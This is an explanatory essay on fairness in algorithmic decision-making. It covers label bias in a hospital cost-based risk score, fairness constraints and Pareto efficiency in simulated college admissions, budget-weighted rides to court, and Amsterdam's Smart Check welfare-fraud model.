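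Both findings hold because hospitals and doctors spend less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport, competing demands from work and children, and poor relations between Black patients and their doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor.

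A simplified calculation shows what this does to a threshold. Suppose that each chronic condition costs k dollars a year to treat, so a patient with n conditions costs k × n. A cut-off of c dollars then selects patients with

n ≥ c / k

If each condition costs $10,000 for white patients and $8,000 for Black patients, a cut-off of $40,000 selects white patients with at least four conditions and Black patients with at least five. Black patients must therefore be sicker than white patients to qualify, and predicting costs more accurately would not change this.

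This is *label bias*, a systematic difference between the recorded outcome and the one that matters. Using arrests to measure crime in Broward County raised the same problem. Corbett-Davies and Goel also give the example of car insurers, who use speeding tickets as a sign of dangerous driving even though police don't ticket all groups equally. Lenders have less trouble with label bias because a missed payment is close to the event they want to predict.

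### What the 46.5 percent figure measures

To estimate how many Black patients the software passed over, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated swaps between white patients above the cut-off and Black patients below it. A Black patient took a white patient's place if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the swaps raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

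The 46.5 percent Black share came from a simulation, not a retrained algorithm, although *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes it as the result of replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation used illnesses from the year being predicted, which a hospital couldn't have known about when it chose patients. In addition, no white patient below the cut-off could gain a place, however ill. The figure therefore measures how unequal the standard was, and a programme that chose the sickest patients of every race would probably have had a smaller Black share.

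The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in what they predicted, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent. One model predicted avoidable costs, meaning the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Model trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
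| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

When the score predicted chronic conditions instead of total costs, the share of selected patients who were Black nearly doubled, and the selected patients accounted for almost the same share of avoidable costs as before. These programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies that lead to expensive care, so even a hospital that cared only about its budget might have done better by predicting something other than total costs.

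Doctors did little to correct the scores. The patients who enrolled were 19.2 percent Black. If the hospital had filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the figure to 29.2 percent.

### Equal false negative rates and 92 lost places

In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies and Goel tested a fairness constraint as a remedy for the way the software failed Black patients. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released, which closely mirrors the hospital's records and covers about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients. They assumed that the programme had places for 2 percent of patients, or about 1,000 people.

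At first they kept cost as the target and predicted whether each patient would be among the most expensive tenth. Their model didn't use race, and its predictions were calibrated for both groups. Failing to help a patient is often worse than helping one who didn't need it, so they considered equal false negative rates, which here means that high-cost patients of either race are equally likely to get a place in the program.

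| | Highest predicted risks | Equal false negative rates |
|---|---|---|
| High-cost patients enrolled | 758 | 747 |
| Black patients enrolled | 205 | 113 |

The constraint moved 92 places from Black patients to white patients who were less likely to have high costs. This lowered both the number of Black patients and the expected number of high-cost patients, so the constraint was Pareto dominated. Demographic parity led to the same result (2 percent of 5,600 patients is 112), and requiring equal false positive rates also reduced the number of Black patients.

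The constraint backfired because Black patients were more likely to have high costs. As in diabetes screening, the single threshold missed a smaller share of the high-cost patients in the riskier group, so equalizing false negative rates meant raising the threshold for that group.

Among women aged 25 to 34, Black patients had lower costs and higher error rates than white patients. In this group, all three constraints increased the number of Black patients in the programme.

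One might therefore require equal error rates only where a minority's rates are worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that a hospital could enrol more young Black women in many ways, each of which would miss a different number of high-cost patients, and that it is unclear why the hospital should choose the one that equalizes error rates. The constraint also doesn't account for why young Black women cost less. They may need fewer places if they are healthier, or more if they have trouble getting care.

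This is a good argument against the constraint, but it doesn't justify the threshold rule, because both columns of the table count expensive patients. When Corbett-Davies and Goel looked at illness instead, they found that Black patients were considerably more likely to have five or more chronic conditions than white patients with the same predicted chance of high costs, so 205 was probably too few.

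Demographic parity is still the wrong criterion when the score predicts a better target. In the original hospital data, Black patients had an average of 1.9 chronic conditions and white patients 1.2, so a programme for the sickest should enrol a larger share of Black patients than of white patients. Demographic parity would have limited Black patients to about 12 percent of the places, less than the 17.7 percent they had under the biased software. An auditor who compared only selection rates might have concluded that the software favoured Black patients.

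Defenders of error rates could do better by counting how many sick patients the programme misses, rather than how many expensive ones. That test could reveal label bias. But a hospital with the data to run it could also train its software to predict illness, which deals with the problem more directly.

### From the sickest to those who would benefit most

The programme may help other patients more than it helps the sickest. Suppose one patient has a 60 percent chance of a hospital stay, which the programme would cut to 55 percent, and another has a 30 percent chance, which it would cut to 15 percent. Ranking by risk favours the first patient, although enrolling the second is three times as likely to prevent a hospital stay.

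In general, let Y(1) be a patient's health with the programme and Y(0) their health without it. The average health of all patients is then

average of Y(0) + share enrolled × average of [Y(1) − Y(0)] among those enrolled

A care management program has a fixed number of places, and patients' average health without the program is the same whoever gets them. To improve average health as much as possible, a hospital should therefore choose the patients with the largest expected gain, Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is a patient's health with the program and Y(0) is their health without it. Risk scores estimate something closer to Y(0), and hospitals assume that the patients with the greatest needs will gain the most.

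Corbett-Davies and Goel found little support for that assumption. They estimated each patient's gain with a simple regression, and its correlation with the patient's number of chronic conditions was only 0.05. The number of conditions therefore accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in estimated gains. They infer that choosing patients by expected benefit could greatly improve health.

The estimate is weak evidence, though. The data are synthetic, and patients did not enter the programme at random, so those who enrolled may have differed from the others in ways the records don't show. Errors in the estimated gains could also hide a real relationship between the gains and illness.

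Past enrolment can also distort predictions of illness. If the programme works, very sick patients who took part will look healthier in the records than they would have been without it. A model trained on those records may then rank similar patients too low, and they may miss the help that kept earlier patients well. Predicting Y(0), the outcome without the programme, avoids this problem but doesn't identify who would gain most.

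Randomized trials provide better evidence. Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, used five, which tested grants for poor families in India, job training, liquorice for sore throats after surgery, acupuncture for headaches, and small classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but risk left much of the variation in benefit unexplained.

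When Sharma and Wilder gave their model part of the outcomes in advance, choosing people by expected benefit did substantially better than choosing by risk. This remained true when they deliberately biased the data, and when they gave more weight to helping people who started out worse off. But no hospital can know outcomes in advance, and the models could not estimate individual benefits accurately from the information that most of the trials had collected. A hospital without much better data may be safer choosing patients by predicted illness.

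Choosing patients by expected benefit also raises fairness problems. Some people think the sickest have a claim to help even when others would gain more from it. And if Black patients gain less because they struggle to get to appointments, a benefit score would rank them lower for much the same reason the cost score did. The hospital might do more good by making appointments easier to get to.

### Does fairness cost accuracy?

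Obermeyer's study has become a standard example for critics who deny that fairness must reduce accuracy. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to the outcome the designers chose. If that outcome is biased, a change that makes a model worse at predicting it may make the model better at its real task. The chronic-conditions model, for example, was worse than the cost model at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2025), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, present evidence that fairness constraints can improve criminal justice decisions too.

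Cofone argues that fairness trades off against accuracy only when three conditions hold: the fairness criterion doesn't involve accuracy, the recorded outcome closely tracks the real one, and the recorded outcome isn't biased. The second and third conditions are sensible, but the first is mistaken. Cofone says equalized odds involves accuracy and so can't conflict with it. But error rates can be equal without being low, and equalizing false negative rates in the care programme reduced the number of high-cost patients enrolled from 758 to 747.

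A fairness constraint may not reduce the bias in the outcome a score predicts. Cost understated Black patients' needs, and the constraint took places away from them. Cofone acknowledges in a footnote that a constraint can correct too little or too much, but this one made the bias worse.

According to Carnegie Mellon University, Rayid Ghani, Kit Rodolfa and Hemank Lamba tested the trade-off in several areas of public policy and found it negligible. With the constraint, the care programme likewise lost only 11 of 758 high-cost patients, or 1.5 percent. But the constraint also removed 45 percent of the Black patients, so a constraint that barely reduces accuracy can still have a large effect on the people it is meant to help.

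Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, conclude that accuracy and fairness are better seen as complements. For a model that is calibrated over the whole population and predicts a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that

weighted miscalibration within groups + weighted error imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group prevalence

The last term is the difference between a group's share of the people who have the outcome and its share of those who don't. The right side is zero if the model is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, which are the exceptions in Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem. Otherwise, halving the model's mean squared error halves the total unfairness divided between the two terms on the left.

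This is a good reason to improve predictions, but only if they predict the right thing. A model that predicted exactly which patients would have high costs would bring the total to zero, but Black patients would still have to be sicker than white patients to get a place.

### Changing the target

The software's maker repeated Obermeyer and colleagues' analysis on about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then trained the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess to 7,758, an 84 percent reduction. They added no fairness constraint and still left race out of the model. They planned to build on this work in a future version of the software.

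Many hospitals have since removed race from clinical tools such as the kidney equation, but that change could not have fixed this software, which never used race. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose a system's target, what alternatives they considered, and why the target is a good measure of the underlying goal. Some existing rules come close, such as the EU AI Act's requirement that some organisations assess how high-risk systems could affect people's rights, although the EU has postponed the relevant provisions. Auditors who start after the target has been set could still approve software that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

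## College admissions and rides to court: choosing between competing goals

Most people agree that a care programme with few places should use them to improve patients' health, but members of a college admissions committee may disagree about how to use the college's few places. One may care most about how many students graduate, another about how many come from groups that seldom reach college. In 2023, Corbett-Davies and Goel rejected the idea that a fairness criterion is a neutral way to settle this disagreement. They found that several popular criteria lead to a class that every member should like less than some other class the college could have admitted.

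The simulation has one million applicants to a college with places for a quarter of them. It builds on a simulation in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022), which had 100,000 applicants and places for half. In both versions, an applicant's race affects their educational opportunities, which affect their preparation for college and their score on an admissions test. Better preparation also raises the test score and the chance of graduating. The admissions committee sees only race and test score. One race, the *target group*, has fewer opportunities on average, and the committee would like to admit more of its members. The equations in the 2022 version imply an average score of 51 for the target group and 60 for everyone else.

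### The Pareto frontier

To illustrate the committee's choice with a smaller example, suppose a college has 125 places and 300 applicants, 100 of them from the target group.

| Chance of graduating if admitted | Target group | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 120 |
| 75% | 40 | 0 |
| 50% | 60 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 80 |

To produce as many graduates as possible, the college admits all 120 applicants with a 90 percent chance of graduating and five with a 75 percent chance. About 112 of them graduate, but only five of the 125 come from the target group. Giving another place to a target-group applicant with a 75 percent chance reduces the expected number of graduates by 0.15. Once the college has admitted all 40 of those applicants, the next ones from the target group have a 50 percent chance, and admitting each of them reduces the expected number by 0.4.

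These choices form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of feasible policies for which doing better on one goal requires doing worse on the other. Committee members can reasonably disagree about which of these policies to pick. But they should all reject a policy below the frontier, because some other policy offers both more graduates and more diversity.

Every policy on the frontier uses a cut-off within each group, because the college could improve any other policy by swapping applicants within a group, as the court could in Broward County. The cut-offs can differ between groups because the committee may be willing to have fewer graduates to get more target-group students. In the 2022 simulation, the committee adds 25 percentage points to each target-group applicant's estimated chance of graduating, which is the same as lowering that group's cut-off by 25 points. In the small example, the same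 bonus would bring in 40 target-group students.

### Five causal criteria

Ordinary equalized odds compares decisions with what later happened. That works poorly for admissions, because being admitted can help someone graduate. The criteria in the simulation therefore use Y(1), whether an applicant would graduate if admitted, and Y(0), whether they would graduate, perhaps from another college, if rejected.

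- *Counterfactual equalized odds*: among applicants who would graduate if admitted, the college admits the same share of each race. It also admits the same share of each race among those who would not graduate.
- *Counterfactual predictive parity*: among the applicants the college rejects, the share who would have graduated if admitted is the same for each race.
- *Principal fairness*: the college admits the same share of each race among applicants with the same Y(0) and Y(1), such as those who would graduate only if admitted. A *conditional* version also compares people who share other chosen traits.
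- *Counterfactual fairness*: applicants with a given race and score have the same chance of admission as they would have had if their race had been different, along with everything that race affects.
- *Path-specific fairness*: the same idea, but only some effects of race count as unfair. A college might object to the effect of schooling on test scores through test preparation, but accept its effect through academic preparation.

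Counterfactual and path-specific fairness both depend on the idea of changing someone's race, which is hard to make precise. Researchers can sometimes avoid the difficulty by changing only what a decision maker perceives, such as the name on a job application.

In the simulation, whenever a policy satisfied one of the five fairness criteria, another feasible policy gave the college a class that was both more diverse and better prepared.

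Counterfactual equalized odds has the same effect in the example of 300 applicants. Suppose the college admits the 40 target-group applicants who have a 75 percent chance of graduating. This admits half of the group's would-be graduates (30 of 60) and a quarter of those who would not graduate (10 of 40). To match both shares among other applicants, the college must admit 70 would-be graduates and 15 people who would not graduate. It can do this only by admitting 72 applicants with a 90 percent chance and 13 with a 40 percent chance, while rejecting 48 others with a 90 percent chance, so it makes more mistakes about these applicants than it otherwise would.

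| Policy | Target-group students | Expected graduates |
|---|---|---|
| As many graduates as possible | 5 | 111.8 |
| 25-point bonus for the target group | 40 | 106.5 |
| More places for the target group | 50 | 102.5 |
| Counterfactual equalized odds, most graduates possible | 40 | 100 |
| Lottery among all applicants | 41.7 | 83.3 |

Every policy that satisfies the criterion produces at most 100 graduates and admits fewer than 43 target-group students. The policy that admits 50 target-group students and is expected to produce 102.5 graduates therefore does better than all of them on both goals.

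### How a fairness criterion becomes a lottery

Counterfactual fairness had the most extreme result in the simulation because it required the college to ignore test scores. Suppose the applicant with the best chance of admission has a 90 percent chance. The criterion requires this to equal the average chance of all the people the applicant might have been if their race had been different. Nobody's chance is above 90 percent, so the average can be 90 percent only if all of those people have a 90 percent chance.

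Now suppose that a change of race could have led to any test score. The applicant could then have had the same score as anyone of the other race, so everyone of that race must also have a 90 percent chance. By the same reasoning in reverse, so must everyone of the applicant's own race. All applicants must therefore have the same chance, and with places for a quarter of them, that chance is at most 25 percent.

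Nilforoshan and colleagues conclude that path-specific fairness requires the same lottery when the unfair path runs from race through education to the test score. This conclusion seems slightly too strong. In their worked example of this path, the score changes but the committee still sees the applicant's real race. It follows only that applicants of the same race must have equal chances, so the college could run a separate lottery for each race, though it would still have to ignore test scores.

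The result depends on what the committee knows and on how race affects scores. If the committee also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could satisfy path-specific fairness by admitting people according to age. If belonging to the target group lowered every applicant's score by exactly nine points, the committee could use ordinary cut-offs, with the target group's cut-off nine points lower. But the effect of race on test scores surely varies from person to person. Some versions of path-specific fairness compare averages over broader sets of applicants, and these don't force a lottery.

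### Which criteria can be efficient

The simulation uses invented equations, so it can't show how common the problem is. Corbett-Davies and Goel therefore proved a general theorem. They assumed that committee members agree on which applicants are worth admitting if there is room and on how to rank applicants within each group, but may disagree about how much weight to give diversity. They proved that, for almost every population, if a policy satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, conditional principal fairness or path-specific fairness, there is an alternative that every member would prefer. This covers counterfactual fairness, which is a special case of path-specific fairness, and a related result covers ordinary equalized odds.

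The reason is mostly that counterfactual equalized odds imposes two equations, while the college has only one free choice. With two groups, a policy on the frontier has two cut-offs, but the college must fill all its places, so choosing one cut-off fixes the other. One equation covers applicants who would graduate if admitted, and the other covers everyone else. The college can choose its cut-offs to satisfy one equation, but the other would then hold only by coincidence, and a small change in the applicants would break it.

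Demographic parity and equal false positive rates each impose only one equation, so the theorem does not cover them. Policies that satisfy them can lie on the frontier. In the small example, demographic parity gives 41.7 places to the target group. If the college fills them with the group's best applicants, it can expect about 106 graduates, and no other policy does better on both goals. In diabetes screening, by contrast, there was no budget and only one best policy, which parity ruled out.

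Being on the frontier is only a weak reason to choose a policy, though. Demographic parity is one point out of many, determined by the group's share of applicants, whether or not anyone on the committee thinks it is worth giving up that number of graduates. A simple constraint can also take places away from the group it is meant to help, as equal false negative rates did in the care programme.

Counterfactual predictive parity also imposes just one equation. In the small example, a policy that admits about 32 target-group students satisfies it and lies on the frontier. But Corbett-Davies and Goel proved that satisfying this criterion is always inefficient if the target group has the lower average chance of graduating and certain assumptions hold about the spread of those chances. Under these conditions, a single cut-off for everybody leaves the rejected members of the target group weaker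 on average than other rejected applicants. To equalize the averages, the college must set a higher bar for the target group, even though it wants more students from that group. It can do this by rejecting some of the target group's stronger applicants or by admitting weaker applicants from the other group.

The theorem's assumption about rankings is easy to doubt. If one committee member gives extra weight to applicants whose parents didn't attend college and another doesn't, they will rank applicants of the same race differently, and the theorem no longer applies. The theorem also doesn't fully cover committees that value a test score only because it predicts graduation in a particular population. Corbett-Davies and Goel solved a special case of that problem but describe the general problem as open. Like the theorem about diabetes screening, this one concerns only exact equality.

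### What the two goals leave out

A defender of counterfactual fairness could accept the mathematics and still object to the two goals. A policy is dominated only relative to a list of goals, and the committee's list has two, preparation and diversity. Someone who thinks it is unfair for an applicant to lose a place because of a bad school has a concern that neither goal measures. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that people may value a fair process for its own sake, but say that supporters of the formal criteria have often not explained the ethical case for them. A supporter of counterfactual fairness would have to explain why a lottery treats applicants more fairly than a cut-off that admits more of the target group, and that would be hard to explain to the target-group applicants who would lose their places.

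Some researchers in causal inference have instead changed what they measure. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reuses the admissions example and accepts that none of the five criteria leads to an efficient policy. It proposes comparing each group's graduation rate under the college's policy with what that rate would be if the college did not exist.

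Ranking applicants by how much admission improves their chance of graduating can favour different people from ranking them by their chance of graduating if admitted. In the equations of the 2022 simulation, a target-group applicant with average preparation for that group has a 50 percent chance of graduating if admitted and a 38 percent chance if rejected. A very well-prepared applicant might have a 95 percent chance if admitted and a 92 percent chance if rejected. A committee that counts its own graduates prefers the second applicant, although admission raises the first applicant's chance about four times as much. As in the care programme, the people with the highest scores are not always the ones who gain most. The committee's preference reflects a weakness in its goals rather than in the theorem.

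### Rides to court

If formal criteria are poor guides, a decision maker can state what outcomes it wants and look for the policy that best achieves them. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2021) worked out this approach in *Learning to Be Fair* for a hypothetical programme that gives people free rides to court. In many American courts, a judge issues a warrant when a defendant misses a court date, and the defendant may spend weeks or months in jail after their next contact with police. Some people miss court because they have no way to get there.

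The study used 22,283 cases from the public defender's office in Santa Clara County, California, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer. The researchers assumed that a ride costs $5 for each mile between a client's home and the courthouse. An office that wants the most court appearances for its money would rank clients by

(chance of appearing with a ride − chance without one) / cost of the ride

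Suppose a ride would raise one client's chance of appearing in court by 40 percentage points but cost $50, and raise another's by 25 points but cost $20. The second client gets priority, because each dollar spent on that ride raises the chance of appearing by more.

This ranking favours people who live near the courthouse. Vietnamese clients in Santa Clara tend to live farther away than white clients. With a budget of about $80,000, the office would spend an average of $7.40 on each white client and $5.38 on each Vietnamese client, even though the formula gives no weight to race. (For this calculation, the researchers assumed that everybody who gets a ride appears in court.)

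An office that dislikes this gap can include it in the goal. In the study's main simulation, the value of a policy was

share of clients who appear − λ × (sum of the groups' spending gaps)

where a group's gap is the difference, in dollars, between average spending on its members and average spending on everyone. The weight λ says how many appearances the office would give up to narrow a gap. The researchers used 0.004, which makes narrowing one group's gap by a dollar worth four court appearances per 1,000 clients.

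A computer can then quickly find the best policy by choosing the probability of each kind of help for each kind of client. If the only choice is whether to give a ride, and each client belongs to one group, the best policy gives rides to clients whose benefit per dollar is above a cut-off, which may differ by group. The policies on the college's frontier also used cut-offs, but here the office ranks people by how much a ride would help.

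### Learning whom to help

A new programme has no records showing whom rides help. The usual solution is a randomised trial, but that spends much of the budget on people who would have come to court anyway. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues proposed learning as the programme runs:

1. Give the first few clients a ride, a transit voucher or nothing, at random.
2. Use the results so far to estimate how much each kind of help would do for each kind of client.
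3. Find the policy with the highest value under those estimates and the budget.
4. Apply it to the next client, see whether they appear in court, and return to step 2.

An office that always trusts its current estimates might never discover that it is wrong about some option. One version of the method therefore uses optimistic estimates, near the top of the plausible range. Options the office has rarely tried have a wide range, so they look attractive until it learns more about them. Another version, called Thompson sampling, picks an estimate at random from the plausible ones.

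The researchers ran 2,000 simulations, each with 1,000 white and Vietnamese clients and an average budget of $5 per person. Both versions lost much less value during the learning period than a randomised trial and learned better policies by the end. Ending the trial early reduced its losses but produced worse policies. Aiming for equal spending also shouldn't require the office to collect much more data. It can calculate how much a policy spends on each group without knowing who will appear in court, so it only has to learn the effects of the help.

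The preference for equal spending reduced the gap, but much of it remained. With the optimistic method, the programme spent $2.21 less than average on each Vietnamese client, compared with $3.36 less when λ was zero. With Thompson sampling, the figures were $1.21 and $2.19. Under the optimistic method, the programme thus spent an average of $2.79 on each Vietnamese client, compared with an average of $5 across all clients. An office that thought this unfair could raise λ, but fewer clients would then appear in court.

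The clients in these simulations are based on real people, but their responses to rides are simulated, so the results support the learning method more than the programme. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that offering rides to everyone may not raise attendance at appointments. They also mention that judges could keep people out of jail more simply by no longer issuing warrants when someone misses court. No choice of λ would have led the office to that policy, because it wasn't among the options.

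### Who sets the weights

To find out what weights people might choose, the researchers surveyed 136 Americans, a sample that matched the country in sex, age and ethnicity. The survey described a place with equal numbers of Black and white residents, where Black residents live farther from the courthouse, so their rides cost more. Respondents chose how to divide the rides, knowing that a more equal division would mean fewer court appearances and more people in jail.

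The large majority gave up some court appearances to provide more rides to Black clients. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to give Black clients more than half of the rides, but the average answer in both parties was about 50 percent. Opinions varied widely within each party, which Chohlas-Wood and colleagues take as a reason not to impose a universal rule.

The survey also supports demographic parity more than that conclusion suggests. With equal numbers of Black and white residents, demographic parity means giving half the rides to each group. That was the average choice in both parties, so an official who adopted parity would have come close to average public opinion. The result might be different where parity required giving up more of other goals or where it harmed both groups, as in diabetes screening, so the survey doesn't justify parity as a general rule. But it suggests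 that many people value equal shares for their own sake, and an approach based on preferences has to account for that.

The office can't derive the weight λ from the survey answers, because respondents divided rides, while the simulation penalised gaps in spending. If Black clients live farther away, giving them half of the rides means spending more than half of the money on them, which the simulated office would count as a gap in their favour. The researchers suggest showing people pairs of realistic outcomes and inferring the weight from their choices, partly because officials may not want to state openly how many court appearances they would give up for equality.

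It is also unclear whose preferences should count. The respondents were members of the public, few of whom are likely to need a ride to court. Clients might care more about avoiding jail than about how the office divides its budget, or they might object to a system that gives them lower priority because they live far away and their rides cost more. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend borrowing from the democratic methods that people use to make laws. But majorities can choose weights that neglect an unpopular minority, and a survey gives that minority no right to refuse those weights.

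Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe raised a related objection in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021). They argued that the leading definitions of fairness accept inequalities that merit seems to justify, and overlook inequality within groups. They asked how an algorithm changes inequality in society, and who has the power to choose its objective. The first question fits well with judging policies by their results. The second also challenges the rides programme, since the researchers chose the goals, the options and the value of λ, and a public defender's office would have similar power over its clients. Writing the weights down at least lets clients see them and argue about them, which is harder when the trade-off is implicit in a fairness criterion.

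### The 2023 admissions ruling

American colleges can't use the group-specific cut-offs on the simulated frontier if the groups are defined by race. In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court barred colleges from explicitly considering race in admissions, which rules out adding 25 points to an applicant's estimated chance because of their race. The Court had upheld a race-conscious admissions programme as recently as 2016. Colleges may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, and seek economic or geographic diversity.

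A committee can therefore still use the same analysis to target low-income or rural applicants. If its real aim is racial diversity, income and geography are imprecise substitutes for race, and it will usually have to give up more graduates for each additional student from its intended group. The ruling concerns admissions, but other public programmes also face legal limits, and employment law restricts cut-offs that differ by race. The public defender's office might not be allowed to directly equalize spending between Vietnamese and white clients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues suggest that it could use geography or economic status instead. In Santa Clara, equalizing spending across neighbourhoods would also help with the original problem that Vietnamese clients lived farther from the courthouse.

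## Amsterdam's welfare checks: a city that tried to satisfy the criteria

Amsterdam is one of the few governments to have built a fairness criterion into a system for real decisions and let outsiders check the result. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation, and adjusted it until, in tests, it wrongly flagged applicants of different nationalities about equally often. In live use the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often, and the city dropped it.

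Much of what outsiders know comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code through a records request. Privacy law kept the city from sharing applicants' data, so city staff ran the reporters' tests and sent back the totals. MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw joined the investigation, which appeared in 2025. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) explains why the city was so careful. The national government had used an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The cabinet resigned over it in 2021.

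### What Smart Check predicted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted an algorithm, Smart Check, to do the caseworker's initial check, so that it could investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

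The model calculated a score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of recorded addresses. The designers left out sex, nationality and age, and also postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. One employee then checked whether the flag was justified, another investigated, and a third made the decision, according to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register.

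The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label that city officials admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training files had this label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### An equal share of wrongful investigations

The city chose to equalize what it called the *false positive share*, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by everyone in the group:

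FP / (TP + FP + FN + TN)

The false positive rate is the share of people who don't need to be investigated but are flagged anyway. Officials reasoned that needless investigations harm people, and that every group should face them at the same rate. They also considered equalizing the share of flags that are wrong, which amounts to predictive parity, but thought this measured the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

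Lighthouse Reports' figures for the city's original model show how much depended on this choice.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 35% | 53% |
| False positive share | 14% | 18% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 44% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

The pattern is the same as with COMPAS. Non-Dutch applicants were wrongly flagged more often, but flags on them were more likely to be correct. The percentages imply that 47 percent of the Dutch and 60 percent of the non-Dutch applications in these data warranted investigation, so using the same threshold for both groups would probably have produced similar gaps even with accurate scores.

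The false positive share can also be equal for two groups whose careful applicants face very different risks of investigation. Suppose 90 percent of one group's applications contain serious errors and the city investigates everyone in the group. The false positive share is 10 percent. In another group, only 10 percent of applications contain such errors, and the city wrongly investigates one in nine of the people who filed correctly. The share is again 10 percent. By this measure the groups carry equal burdens, even though every careful applicant in the first group is investigated. The measure does have the advantage of needing outcomes only for people the city flagged, whereas calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order.

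### Reweighting the training files

Before deploying the model, the city tested it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 percent more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. It also wrongly flagged men 14 percent more often than women. The city then ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

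To correct the model, the city *reweighted* its training data, making some past files count for more and others for less. The standard formula, which Kamiran and Calders proposed in 2012, gives each file the weight

(share of files from the group × share of files with the label) / share of files with both

Suppose there are 100 Western and 100 non-Western files, and 40 of the Western and 60 of the non-Western ones are worth investigating. Each Western file worth investigating gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.25, and each such non-Western file gets 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.3 = 0.83. For the remaining files, the weights are reversed, with 0.83 for Western files and 1.25 for non-Western ones. Each group now has the equivalent of 50 files worth investigating, so treating signs of a foreign background as signs of a faulty application no longer improves the model's predictions on the weighted data. Amsterdam's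 weights likewise gave more weight to Western files worth investigating and less to non-Western ones, and did the reverse for the remaining files.

Whether reweighting improves the scores depends on why the files differed. If caseworkers had been too quick to find fault with foreigners, it removes some of that error. If the groups really did differ, it makes the model underestimate one group's risk and overestimate the other's.

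On past data, the method made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal, as the city wanted. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, and men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The model also treated full-time parents worse relative to other applicants than before, which the city had not checked for.

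Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, which slightly overstates the case, since a more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, worried that balancing the totals for migrants would not protect migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighbourhoods, and that the city would struggle to detect bias against groups that small.

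### The live pilot

The pilot ran for a few months in spring and summer 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than others. Parents also fared worse than people without children.

The model didn't save work either. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations mostly increased, while the chance that an investigation turned up a problem hardly changed. The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam, however, reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. More investigations with the same success rate would mean more false positives, so the two accounts conflict unless they are based on different comparisons. The reporters published their data and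 code, which is a reason to prefer their account. But they say the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications.

It may be fair to call the bias "inconclusive." If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women and the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of the men, a 22 percent excess among women would mean 98 women wrongly flagged, compared with 80 men. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20 percent of the men, the probability would be about one in thirty. The city was also checking several groups at once, which made it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

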